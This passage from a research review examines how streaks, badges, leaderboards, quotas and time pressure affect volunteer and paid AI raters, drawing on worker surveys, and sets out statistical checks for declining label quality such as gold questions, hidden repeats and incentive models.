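Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, analysed the activity of 433,138 programmers before and after GitHub removed streak counters from user profiles. The share of people on a streak of more than 20 days had one of its largest drops in three years. Some programmers who had publicly set out to contribute for 100 days in a row gave up. But most people on streaks longer than 200 days didn't stop straight away.

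Weekend activity also fell compared with weekdays, and days on which a programmer made exactly one contribution became less common. These changes suggest that the counters had encouraged some people to work on days when they would otherwise have rested, and to do just enough to keep the count going.

GitHub removed the counters for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. Something else could have changed that month, and the start of summer might have reduced weekend work anyway. But when holidays and site outages broke streaks, the number of people on 20-day streaks recovered about 20 days later, whereas long streaks became permanently less common after the counters disappeared. Together with the fall in single contributions, this makes their removal a convincing explanation.

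Moldon and colleagues suspect that contributions made to keep a streak going weren't very productive. But they didn't measure code quality, and a single contribution can be an important fix.

Even people who rarely miss a day will usually break a long streak. Someone with a 95% chance of working on any given day has only a 0.6% chance of working 100 days in a row. With a 99% chance each day, that rises to 37%. A bonus for unbroken daily work would push AI raters to work when they are ill or tired, and would tempt them to submit a few careless labels on a day off. A target of four days a week would encourage regular work and leave them much more time to rest.

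### Awards that people don't expect

In an experiment published in 2017, the economist Jana Gallus tested an award that people could not work toward because they did not know about it. The experiment involved about 4,000 new editors on the German-language Wikipedia. Gallus chose some of them at random to receive the award, which was purely symbolic and which experienced editors had created to welcome promising newcomers.

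Newcomers who received the award were about 20% more likely to still be editing the following month, and some of the effect lasted for a year. Recipients were chosen at random, so the award did not simply go to people who would have stayed anyway, which is a problem with most comparisons between people with and without badges.

The award gave recipients no number of edits to aim for and no streak to protect. It may have worked because it showed them that someone had noticed their contribution. If so, an AI company that sent every new rater the same automatic badge might benefit much less.

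The result is about whether people stayed, so it doesn't show that they edited better. The volunteers also had no wages at stake. A badge is unlikely to keep a contractor who is looking for better-paid work, although one deciding between two similar jobs might appreciate some recognition.

### Points for neglected items

Avicaching is a game within eBird, a project in which birdwatchers report the species they have seen. It is designed to get them to go to different places, whereas most leaderboards are designed to get people to do more. Birdwatchers prefer convenient places and places with interesting birds, so eBird has many reports from some areas and hardly any from others. Where there are few reports, scientists have trouble telling whether a species is absent or nobody has looked for it.

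Avicaching offers birdwatchers points for visiting neglected places. *Behavior Identification for Incentivizing Citizen Science Exploration* describes it as a two-stage game. First, the organisers decide how many points each place is worth. Then the birdwatchers choose where to go, weighing the points against their usual preferences. The researchers used records of these choices to model how strongly points influence people, and an algorithm used the model to set rewards that would spread visits more evenly.

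The rewards reduced the bias in where people went birdwatching, and the extra observations clearly improved the models that predict where species live. The reward matched the project's needs unusually well. The points also depended on where people looked, not on what they reported, so they gave people no reason to make up sightings of rare birds.

AI companies could use the same approach where raters can choose their tasks. If raters avoided long medical conversations, for example, a company could offer more points for those and adjust the amount as the backlog shrank. Raters would earn the same points whichever answer they preferred. But the points might attract raters who know little about medicine, so the company would still need to restrict the tasks to qualified people. It would also need to check whether raters who respond to points have different preferences from those who don't.

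### Speed and gaming the score

In *Promotion/Level-Up System*, a forum discussion on the Zooniverse project Disk Detective, the volunteer bjy21 said that ranks like Old Weather's would encourage them to do more. An administrator replied that rewarding people for the number of classifications can lead to quick, sloppy work and can intimidate newcomers. The administrator spoke from experience with such projects but gave no measurements.

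A leaderboard that counts labels can reward speed over accuracy. If one rater does 60 labels an hour and gets 90% right, while another does 40 an hour and gets 97% right, the faster rater ranks first despite making 6 mistakes an hour, compared with 1.2 for the slower one.

The company could deduct points for mistakes. If each label earns one point and each mistake costs $k$, the careful rater comes out ahead when

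$$40 - 1.2k > 60 - 6k$$

which means that $k$ must be more than about 4.2. But the company can detect mistakes only on gold questions. If those make up 5% of the work, each one that a rater gets wrong must cost about 20 times as much, or more than 83 points. The faster rater would miss one about every three hours and the careful rater about every 17 hours, so luck would have a large influence on each day's ranking. A monthly score would be fairer, but raters would wait longer for feedback.

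People also adjust their behaviour to the exact rule for earning a reward. Moldon and colleagues cite research on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The research found that users changed what they did as they approached a badge's threshold and soon returned to their old habits after earning it. This measured change is evidence that people work towards a score, but it doesn't show that they cheated or that their contributions got worse.

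Scoring people on correct answers also causes problems when the organisers don't know all of those answers. Marshall and colleagues give the example of PH1b, a planet in an unusual star system that Planet Hunters volunteers helped discover. A scoring system based on what astronomers expected to see wouldn't have included it. Someone rating AI responses could likewise lose points for noticing a subtle error that the research team missed.

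The evidence for the main side effects varies considerably in strength.

| Side effect | Measured | Only reported or suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Speed over care | Mekler and colleagues found no significant fall in quality | Old Weather volunteers and a Disk Detective administrator feared careless work |
| Gaming the score | Stack Overflow users changed their activity to earn badges | Harm to the quality of their contributions |
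| Working to keep a streak | Weekend work and single-contribution days fell after GitHub removed its counters | Lower-quality work on those days |
| Discouragement of people far behind | Leaderboards worked best while top places were within reach | Old Weather volunteers felt they couldn't catch up |
| A change in who remains | Both poor and excellent classifiers became less active in an early Galaxy Zoo test | Their reasons for leaving |

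### Tiers and quotas in AI rating work

Ranks can matter more to paid raters than to volunteers, because they may affect who gets work. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon gives some workers "Masters" status based on past performance, and clients can pay an extra fee to reserve tasks for them. A rater who loses this status can lose income, whereas Wendolkowski lost only a symbolic rank in Old Weather. OpenAssistant's contributors were also volunteers, so its leaderboards were closer to Old Weather's ranks.

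Comparing top-tier raters with everyone else won't show whether the tier makes people work better, because the platform chose those raters for being good. Comparing the same raters before and after promotion can also mislead. Suppose every rater on a project is right 90% of the time. On 20 gold questions, about 12% of them will get a perfect score by luck. If the platform promotes those raters, their average on the next 20 questions will fall from 100% to about 90%, and a manager might conclude that promotion had made them complacent. Raters who received a warning after an unlucky low score would seem to improve for the same reason.

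Gallus's method avoids this. A company could choose raters who all qualify for a higher tier, promote a random half immediately, and promote the rest two months later. Any consistent difference between the halves during those two months would be an effect of the promotion. Both halves should judge some of the same pairs, so that the company can see whether promotion changes which answers raters prefer as well as how many pairs they judge.

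A daily quota works like a recurring badge threshold. A rater who must finish 100 comparisons may pay less attention to the last 20 than to the first 20, especially late in the day. Tiredness could cause the same decline. To separate the two effects, the company could randomly assign raters quotas of 80, 100 or 120 and compare their accuracy on gold questions at the same point in the day. If the quota makes people rush, raters with higher quotas should be less accurate even in their first 80 comparisons, before the groups have done different amounts of work.

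## What volunteers and paid raters report

Logs and experiments can show that raters left or sped up, but usually not why. The simplest way to find out is to ask them, though people don't always know their own reasons, and those who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it.

### Why volunteers say they take part

Joe Cox and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Zooniverse volunteers and found that their strongest motive was learning more about a subject, followed by being part of a community. Many also wanted an escape, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Citizen science volunteers driven by desire to learn*. In an earlier survey by Jordan Raddick and colleagues, helping science was the top motive among Galaxy Zoo volunteers. The results may differ because the volunteers did, but researchers also categorize motives differently, so a ranking depends partly on the questionnaire.

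Bible and Clarke-De Reza studied environmental projects in the Mid-Atlantic region of the United States and found that volunteers endorsed different motives in a survey than in an interview.

Some researchers ask what people get from the work instead of why they joined. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, two of the psychologists behind the research on crowding out, argue that people stay motivated when an activity meets their needs for autonomy (freedom to act as they wish), competence (the ability to do the task well) and relatedness (a connection with others). Dowthwaite, Spence and colleagues (2025) surveyed Zooniverse volunteers about these needs for *Exploring the Relationship between Basic Psychological Needs and Motivation*. Volunteers reported more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, with autonomy the best supported need and relatedness the least. *Engaging the Crowds*, from Horizon Digital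 Economy Research, describes what is probably the same survey, of 2,500 participants.

High autonomy is unsurprising on a website where people choose their project, their hours and when to stop. Anyone who felt constrained had probably left before the survey. An AI company can't expect its paid raters to report the same autonomy, because they usually lack much of this freedom.

Low relatedness is harder to interpret, because volunteers may miss having company or Zooniverse may attract people who like working alone. Cox's respondents ranked community second among their motives, yet the Galaxy Zoo message about community had no clear effect, and the Gravity Spy invitation to join a community did no better than the others. The motives people report therefore may not reliably predict which messages will keep them working.

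### How long crowd workers say they would stay

*Longitudinal Loyalty* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 300 crowd workers who had taken part in studies with repeated sessions, 100 each from the platforms Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Toloka. The table shows the average answers.

| Platform | Days they would commit to, at 15 minutes a day | Hours a day they would spare for long studies | Acceptable hourly pay |
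|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 19 | 2.9 | $13.19 |
| Prolific | 29 | 1.7 | $10.58 |
| Toloka | 17 | 3.8 | $8.49 |

Across the three platforms, people would commit to about three weeks on average and wanted about $10.75 an hour. A few people willing to continue for months could have raised that average a lot. Even so, three weeks at 15 minutes a day is only a little over five hours of work. Hata and colleagues' raters needed about that long just to complete the 100 tasks that qualified them for the analysis.

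When people were asked why they would turn down a long study, they cited its length in 71% of answers and the frequency of its sessions in 29%. Those seem to have been the only reasons listed, so people had little chance to cite low pay. When asked about the downsides of taking part, they mentioned getting paid only at the end (31% of answers), the long commitment (28%) and the inflexible schedule (27%) about equally often. Lack of variety came last, at 14%, but nearly half of the studies they described had sessions of about 15 minutes, which leaves little time to get bored.

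People also explained why they returned for a second session. Of the 272 answers about the work itself, 112 mentioned good pay, 100 said the work was interesting and 54 said it was easy. Many wanted payment after each session, which would also help them trust the organiser.

Some raters feared that an organiser might reject their work partway through a long study and damage their record on the platform. Ho and colleagues' experiments suggest that fear of rejection can make people more careful on a short job. Over several months, it might instead lead raters to avoid difficult items or give the verdict they think a reviewer wants.

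The respondents said they had finished 98% of the long studies they described. But Soprano and colleagues apparently asked about studies that people "had completed", and recruited many of them because they had long work records. Roitero and colleagues had earlier repeated a fact-checking job at monthly intervals, and about 50% of people who started a task abandoned it. Fan and colleagues invited the same workers back every day for 20 days, close to the average commitment in the survey, and saw return rates fall sharply. A company that planned its staffing around what people say they will do would probably run short of raters.

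### Raters working on Google's Gemini

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned engineering company, employs raters in the United States to work on Google's AI products, including the Gemini chatbot. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reported that generalists started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually had a master's or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May, after laying off hundreds.

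In February 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union filed a federal complaint against the company, alleging that GlobalLogic had banned discussion of wages on its internal forums and fired a team leader, Ricardo Levario, for raising the subject (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). Google replied that the raters were Hitachi's employees and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. It also said that it expects suppliers to treat workers fairly and audits them against its code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer.

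The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), worked with TechEquity, an advocacy group, to survey 160 people who do data work for AI companies and interview 15 of them between April and July 2025. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. The union announced the results that September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

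AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers employees of 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. The median respondent earned $15 an hour and was paid for 29 hours of work a week. Respondents included search raters, writers and people who check online content for safety, so the percentages describe AI data workers in general, not only those who compare chatbot answers.

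### Too little time to check

Many raters have to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. One fact-checker who worked on Google projects through a GlobalLogic subcontractor had five minutes per task and felt like "a factory worker for knowledge". Another recalled a manager warning raters to get their times down because the company hadn't yet secured the project. If that account is accurate, the limit reflected competition between vendors more than the time the task required.

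In the survey, 69% of respondents had to finish tasks within set times, and more than half of those thought the times were often too short for accurate work. A Telus rater described getting five minutes' pay for checking a video that took ten. At $14 an hour, which two other Telus raters reported earning, that rater would effectively make $7 an hour. A former rater for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for expert work, said that some tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing. A rater with five minutes left on such a task has a strong reason to submit it before they finish checking.

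More than 60% of the raters with time limits said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for lack of time. This could affect who labels the hardest items. Suppose nobody changes how they judge, but the careful half of a team skips 60% of long answers while the other half hurries and skips only 10%. The hurried half will then supply 69% of the labels for long answers.

Raters may also take shortcuts, sometimes because managers tell them to. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater, said in a video interview that managers had told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, rather than spend an hour on research. NVIDIA banned its raters from asking a language model for help. A company might want such a ban because a model can repeat its own mistakes. If Gemini gives a false date in an answer and repeats it when the rater checks, the rater will probably mark the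 answer as correct, and using five raters won't help if they all check with Gemini.

None of these accounts includes accuracy measurements from before and after a time limit changed, and Hata and colleagues found that faster work isn't always worse. Time limits seem most likely to harm fact-checking, because a rater may have to open several sources to find one error.

### Unclear standards

Only 14% of survey respondents said their employer had made it completely clear how they would be judged, while 36% found the measures very unclear. One fact-checker described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all unusable work. Frequent revisions could easily lead two raters to apply different rules to the same kind of answer.

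AWU-CWA and TechEquity also say that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for, but this figure includes everyone except the 13% who said it never happened. About 46% said it happened several times a week or more, which is still a serious problem.

A GlobalLogic rater in Texas said raters had to reach 97% accuracy with almost no training, using documents that didn't cover many of the answers they saw. That target is reasonable for plain factual questions but very hard to meet honestly on matters of judgment. When Abercrombie and colleagues had crowd workers relabel deliberately contentious items after two weeks, the new labels matched the workers' own earlier ones only 74% of the time. A rater held to 97% on such items would score better by learning the reviewer's preferences than by using their own judgment.

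According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic also limited how many questions its content moderators could ask one another. This could make labels better or worse. Raters who confer may agree for the wrong reason, as the Setswana students perhaps did. But if the instructions don't cover a case, raters who can't discuss it will each invent their own rule.

Tasks could change as suddenly as instructions. One GlobalLogic rater spent a year learning to judge chatbot answers for accuracy and tone, then began getting unrelated tasks that changed from day to day. Some of the rater's skill presumably carried over, but the rest was lost.

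Google also changed what raters should do with subjects they didn't know, the news site TechCrunch reported in December 2024. It had previously encouraged them to pass specialised answers to someone with the necessary expertise, but now encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. This makes some sense because a layperson can judge whether a medical answer is clear. But a rating of clarity may be used to train the reward model as if it were a rating of the whole answer. Non-experts may also share a preference for confident explanations, which averaging their labels wouldn't remove.

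Such judgments can be difficult. A model had suggested that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder caused by certain drugs, and one rater called this "completely false". But in a 2013 guideline, the American Academy of Neurology said that ginkgo probably helps and that doctors should consider it. The model may well have overstated the benefit, but labeling the whole idea as made up would also have been wrong.

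A former Outlier rater with a business background said that someone without one had marked their work down. Managers then advised raters to raise their average by doing more good work rather than appealing. If experts learn that unusual but correct answers lower their scores, they may start giving the answers a non-expert would expect.

### Distressing material

Some raters have to judge violent or abusive content so that AI systems learn to filter it out. Rachael Sawyer, who worked on such a project at GlobalLogic, told Fraizer that she received a waiver acknowledging the risk to mental health. She didn't sign it, and the company seems not to have pursued it. In the union survey, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their job if they refused. Most could opt out or move to another project, but a Telus rater feared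 that doing so would leave them without work.

*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP story published in Dawn, describes lawsuits in which workers accuse Scale AI of exposing them to traumatising material without adequate safeguards. Scale AI declined to discuss the cases but said it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and provides mental health resources and an anonymous hotline.

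Opting out protects raters, but it also changes who supplies the labels. The remaining raters may be those least troubled by violence or those who most need the money, and they may disagree with those who left about which answers are harmful. Strain could also change how an individual rater labels answers, as the rater state bias proposal suggests, but none of these accounts includes labels that could test that idea.

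### Losing people who know the work

Raters often describe layoffs and suspensions that came without warning. At GlobalLogic, Sawyer said, people learned they had lost their jobs when their logins stopped working on a Monday morning. In the survey, 31% of respondents said a company had suspended them at some point, and most of those were not paid while suspended. One Outlier rater regained access after three months only because a manager intervened. The rater suspected that an automatic system had flagged the account by mistake.

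Expert contractors such as Katya and Fowler have also lost projects soon after joining them. If projects are often cancelled, a larger share of labels would come from the first weeks of a contract, when raters are still learning the instructions.

GlobalLogic's layoffs didn't necessarily lower average quality, because the company might have kept its most accurate raters. But one worker with a PhD said that companies let people go at random, whether or not they did good work. Raters can't see their colleagues' scores, so this is weak evidence about how managers chose whom to keep. The belief could still affect labels, because raters who think careful work won't protect their jobs have less reason to do it. If managers also track speed more closely than accuracy, fear of dismissal is likely to make raters work faster rather than more carefully.

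Raters may also lose their sense of purpose. In the survey, 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. Chandler and Kapelner found that people who thought their work was pointless did it less carefully, but believing that your work will help replace you isn't quite the same as believing it is pointless. The survey results don't include a measure of whether those 36% rated answers differently.

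### Who answers, and what their answers leave out

AWU-CWA and TechEquity wanted to document poor conditions and improve them, and people with a grievance have more reason to answer such a survey. If 30% of all raters think their time limits are too short, and these raters are three times as likely to respond as everyone else, about 56% of respondents would report the problem even if everyone answered truthfully. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias.

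Volunteer surveys, by contrast, tend to overstate satisfaction, because bored or frustrated volunteers have often left before the questionnaire arrives. Comparing contented Zooniverse volunteers with unhappy GlobalLogic raters therefore does not show that pay caused the difference.

The union survey includes some favourable answers, which are more persuasive because they don't help the campaign. Many respondents liked working from home and choosing their own hours. About a third reported a disability, and some said they needed the job because ordinary workplaces didn't suit them. These raters may stay in conditions that would make others quit.

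People are also unreliable judges of their own accuracy. A rater who reports making more mistakes under pressure may only be noticing more of them. Markiewicz and colleagues suspected this of their raters. Confidentiality agreements make raters' reports harder to check, because raters often can't show outsiders the tasks or instructions they are complaining about.

The companies could check much of this against their own records, but their public replies dealt with employment and support for workers, not label quality. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, names the research network Fairwork as one of the few independent groups that assess vendors systematically. Fairwork interviews managers as well as workers, so companies can dispute complaints. But it assesses how fairly platforms treat their workers, so a high score doesn't show that a vendor's labels are accurate.

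## Models and methods for detecting a decline in rating quality

Surveys can show a company that its raters feel rushed, but not whose labels have got worse or when. The company has to build checks into the work to find that out. The table compares five common checks. Here, hidden repeats are items that a rater unknowingly judges twice within one batch, and a fixed set is a group of items that every rater judges in every batch.

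| Problem | Gold questions reveal it? | Hidden repeats? | Fixed set? | Overlap between raters? | Timing and click patterns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater starts clicking at random | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| One rater starts always picking the longer answer | If some longer answers are wrong | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| The whole team comes to prefer shorter answers | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | No | No |
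| A rater copies a language model from the start | Rarely | Rarely | No | Rarely | Sometimes |

### How many gold questions a check needs

Suppose a rater's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Each week, a manager checks the rater's answers to 20 gold questions and flags anyone who gets 15 or fewer right. A rater who is still at 90% has about a 4% chance of being flagged. A rater who has fallen to 80% has only a 37% chance, so the manager will probably miss the decline in any given week.

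Larger samples work much better. If the manager pools 100 questions and flags anyone with 84 or fewer right, the chance of catching the fall rises to 87%, with about the same rate of false alarms. But at 20 questions a week this takes five weeks, and by then a rater who does 1,000 comparisons a week will have made about 500 extra mistakes. Pooling also makes recent changes harder to detect. If the rater's accuracy fell only at the start of the fifth week, 80 of the 100 answers come from before the fall, and the chance of a flag is about 14%.

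Running the weekly check five times doesn't solve the problem. It would have a 90% chance of flagging the declining rater at least once, but also a 20% chance of flagging a steady rater. In a team of 50 steady raters, the check would wrongly flag about two people every week.

A two-stage check does better. The manager could give anyone who fails the weekly check another 100 gold questions straight away, and act only if they get 84 or fewer right. This would catch the fall within five weeks about 86% of the time, and would wrongly flag a steady rater less than 1% of the time. Steady raters would answer only about four extra questions a week on average.

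All these figures assume that gold questions are as hard as the rest of the work. If the gold questions are so easy that the same decline lowers the rater's score on them only from 99% to 97%, the weekly check will almost never flag it.

### A project with 80 hidden repeats per rater

Hidden repeats also work for matters of taste. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues used them in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (October 2026), a study of the phrase "rather than", which was about seven times as common in language-processing papers in 2026 as in 2019. Two of the researchers, one five years past a PhD and the other 17, read 1,000 sentences containing the phrase. They marked each use as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing which year the sentence came from.

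The two raters judged sentences in two batches on different days. Each batch repeated 40 of its early sentences later, mixed in with new ones, so each rater judged 80 sentences twice.

| | Junior rater | Senior rater |
|---|---|---|
| Same label both times | 61 of 80 (76%) | 67 of 80 (84%) |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| Switched between "legitimate" and "unsure" | 11 | 11 |

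Neither rater showed signs of becoming more easily annoyed within a batch, but 80 repeats are too few to say much about a rare label. If a rater had gone from finding 8% of uses annoying to 12%, that would have added only about three changes.

The repeats also couldn't reveal a change between batches, because both judgments of a sentence came from the same batch. The senior rater found 5.6% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no clear trend within either. Chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in 20. The senior rater's figure fell back to 5.0% in a later set of sentences, so the rise looks more like a passing mood than drift. The junior rater's figure was about 11.5% in both batches but 17.9% in the later set, and this rater reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase.

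The later set contained different sentences, many of them from papers written by AI, so any difference in the ratings could come from the sentences rather than the raters. Repeating 40 sentences from the first batch in each later batch would have made it much easier to tell whether the raters had changed.

### Separating changes in raters from changes in items

Suppose a company asks raters to flag answers that contain a serious fault. They flag 20% of the model's new answers in March and 14% in June. The drop could mean that the model improved or that the raters now flag fewer faults. To help tell which, the company also has them judge a fixed set of old answers in both months, and they flag 30% of those in March. If they flag about 30% again in June, the model has probably improved. If they flag clearly fewer, the raters' judgments have probably shifted, which could explain some or all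 of the drop.

| Share of the fixed set flagged in June | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 30% | The raters haven't changed, and the new answers are six points better |
| 24% | The raters have become more lenient, and the new answers are no better |
| 36% | The raters have become stricter, and the new answers are about 12 points better |

The calculation subtracts the change on the fixed set from the change on the new answers. In the last row, there was a fall of six points on the new answers and a rise of six on the fixed set, so the result is a fall of 12 points.

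This comparison works only if the raters' standards changed equally for both groups of answers. If raters have become more lenient about faulty code and the fixed set contains no code, the company will wrongly credit the model with an improvement. The comparison should also include only raters who were present and rested in both months.

The set can be small. If ten raters each judge 40 old answers a month and randomly change their minds about a fifth of them, the team's overall figure will typically move by about two points, so a six-point change would be hard to explain by chance.

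Raters may recognise the old answers, though, and repeat their earlier verdicts from memory. Replacing ten of the 40 every month would reduce this problem and still leave 30 in common from one month to the next.

After their Setswana project, Abdulmumin and colleagues recommended having raters label the same small set of items at the start of every batch. This can warn a team of problems before it labels the rest, but it misses fatigue later in the batch, so some of those items should come near the end. They also suggested that all raters finish a batch within about 48 hours, or label the same tweets together in a live online session. Agreement would probably rise, but perhaps only because the raters conferred.

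### Timing and click patterns

Timing checks are easy to run because they need only the activity log. Abdulmumin and colleagues propose an alert when a rater's average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8, so that the team can take a break or discuss the instructions. But a change in the mix of tweets can also push the average above 1.8.

Companies that collect preference labels can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which answer appears on the left. An attentive rater will then pick the left side about half the time, whatever the quality of the answers, and the average run of choices on the same side will be about two. Over 500 comparisons, chance will usually keep that average between 1.8 and 2.2. A rater who clicks the same side as last time without reading on one pair in five will average about 2.5. But someone who clicks entirely at random will also average about two, so this check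 will usually miss them.

Time of day may be a better warning sign than speed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms in a workshop. They correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning, a difference that a weekly average would hide.

### When a model assumes that accuracy is constant

When several raters judge the same items, a company can see whether one of them has moved away from the rest and can estimate accuracy without an answer key. The crowdsourcing survey by Jin and colleagues describes two ways to deal with weak raters. One is to remove them, which platforms often do using an entry quiz and then gold questions hidden in the work. This usually means throwing away all their answers and paying others to redo them. The other is to keep every answer and combine them. A majority vote gives each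 rater equal weight, while statistical models give more weight to better raters.

The classic example is the Dawid-Skene model. It starts by treating the majority verdicts as correct and estimates each rater's accuracy against them. It then recalculates the verdicts with more weight on the accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. When there are two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally common, a rater with accuracy $p$ gets a weight of

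$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The model assumes that $p$ never changes. Suppose a rater is right 95% of the time in the first month and 65% in the second. The model estimates $p$ as the average, 80%, and gives all their labels a weight of 1.39. The right weights would be 2.94 for the first month and 0.62 for the second, so the model gives too little weight to the first month's labels and too much to the second's.

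Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary raters who each get five out of ten labels right. Alice alternates between right and wrong, while Bob gets only one of the first six right and then all of the last four. Despite their equal accuracy, Bob looks much more likely to continue doing well.

Jung and colleagues' model gives each rater a hidden level of performance, $x$, which carries over in part from one label to the next:

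$$x_t = c + \varphi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t \qquad P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_t}}$$

Here $\varphi$ is how much of the previous level carries over, $c$ is a constant push up or down, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. For a rater like Bob, with $c = 0.1$, $\varphi = 0.9$ and a starting level of −1, the chance of a correct label rises from 27% at the start to 58% after ten labels and eventually to about 73%, ignoring random variation.

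When $\varphi$ is between 0 and 1, as here, the rater tends to return to the same long-run level. The model therefore suits temporary changes such as fatigue better than drift, in which the long-run level moves. In an earlier model, Donmez and colleagues set $\varphi$ to 1 and $c$ to 0, so changes don't fade. That is closer to drift, but they tested the model only in simulations.

Jung and colleagues tested their model on 63 crowd workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. The model used each person's first ten labels to estimate their pattern, then predicted, one at a time, whether the rest would be correct. When the researchers left out predictions that were too close to call, the model was 79% accurate, compared with 71% for a method that used only the person's accuracy so far. The workers' labels were only 59% accurate, so there was plenty of variation to predict.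 Predicting "correct" every time would be hard to beat for a steady rater who is right 95% of the time.

The researchers also knew whether every earlier label was right. A company usually knows this only for gold questions. If one label in 50 is a gold question and $\varphi$ is 0.9, only about 0.5% of the rater's level at one gold question carries over to the next. The company could still detect a slow decline over weeks, but not one that lasts half an hour.

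Newer models have the same limitation. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* trained a neural network to decide whether a person or a computer should classify each item, based partly on the person's recent results. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it outperformed a method that ignored time. But the people in these tests were all simulated, some with accuracy curves taken from real raters. The method also needs someone to verify at least some of the person's answers.

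### When pay depends on the test

Raters may adjust their effort to a check if they know their pay depends on it. Economists study such problems with *principal-agent models*, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work it can't fully observe. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies such a model to AI companies and their raters.

In the model, a rater judges a share $\eta$ of pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. The rater knows $\eta$, but the company sees only the results of a check on $n$ labels. The company first announces how pay will depend on those results, and the rater then chooses $\eta$ by weighing the likely pay against the effort.

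The company can compare the rater's labels with an expert's or use hidden repeats. Either way, the chance of a match is

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ now measures how informative the check is. For an expert check, it depends on how strongly people prefer one answer. For repeats, it depends on how often a careful rater makes the same choice twice. The table applies the formula to four cases.

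| Check | Match rate of a rater who is always careful | Match rate of a rater who is careful 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, on pairs that split careful people 60 to 40 | 52% | 51.6% |
| Expert, on pairs that split them 95 to 5 | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| Repeats, if careful raters make the same choice 99% of the time | 99% | 89.2% |
| Repeats, if they do so 68% of the time | 68% | 64.4% |

Checking raters' labels against an expert's is nearly useless for the pairs closest in quality, because careful people often disagree with the expert too. Liu and colleagues proved a lower bound on the errors of any such check and applied it to four existing sets of preference data. For three of them, even the best possible check would need about 100 to 500 labels from each rater. A company that could afford to have experts inspect that many labels every week could have them do the rating instead.

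The paper recommends hidden repeats instead, but their advantage depends on how consistent careful raters are. In its main simulations of pay, careful raters make the same choice on a repeat 99% of the time, although the paper reports similar patterns for other values. In the small repeat test on chatbot answers, people made the same choice only 68% of the time, and perhaps less often on close pairs, a difference that the model does not include. Repeats may still be better than an expert check on close pairs, but probably by much less than in the simulations.

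The model also assumes that careless raters choose at random, so a company that relied on it would pay the bonus to a rater who always picks the longer answer.

The paper then compares two ways to pay raters. One is a basic wage plus a bonus for passing the test, and the other is pay that rises steadily with the test score. If a rater's effort were fixed, lengthening the test would quickly make the right result almost certain. But when a longer, more precise test makes a comfortable pass nearly certain, a strategic rater can save effort by easing off until they are only slightly above the pass mark, so some risk of failing remains.

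Liu and colleagues proved that with a bonus, the company's loss from not being able to observe effort shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels in the test. Increasing the test from 100 labels to 10,000 would reduce the loss only about 14-fold. With pay that rises steadily with the score, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, or 100-fold in this example, and no payment scheme can improve on that rate. These results apply to long tests and don't give the loss for a test of 20 questions.

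The proofs assume that raters dislike financial risk and that they calculate exactly how much effort they need to make. Real raters may not be this precise. For example, Hata and colleagues' raters worked about as carefully when the pass mark was low as when it was high.

### Choosing good gold questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof about bonuses to a wider range of tests. It concludes that gold questions should have clear answers, because otherwise a wrong answer might just reflect different taste. They should also look like ordinary items, because raters who recognise a test can be careful on the test alone. The paper recommends using a few dozen to a hundred gold questions, since raters can learn to spot a small set.

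One proposed way to find suitable pairs is to have a reward model pick those where it is most confident about the better answer, and then have experts check them. In a trial on six sets of preference data, the reward model's choice matched the existing label for more than 90% of its most confident tenth of pairs in most of the sets.

They also ran an experiment with 90 people on the crowd work platform Prolific. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and people who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic fee. Half of the participants saw gold questions that looked like all the others, while the rest saw gold questions with a sentence that identified them as attention checks and named the answer to choose.

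| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other pairs, people who passed | Accuracy on other pairs, people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Openly an attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

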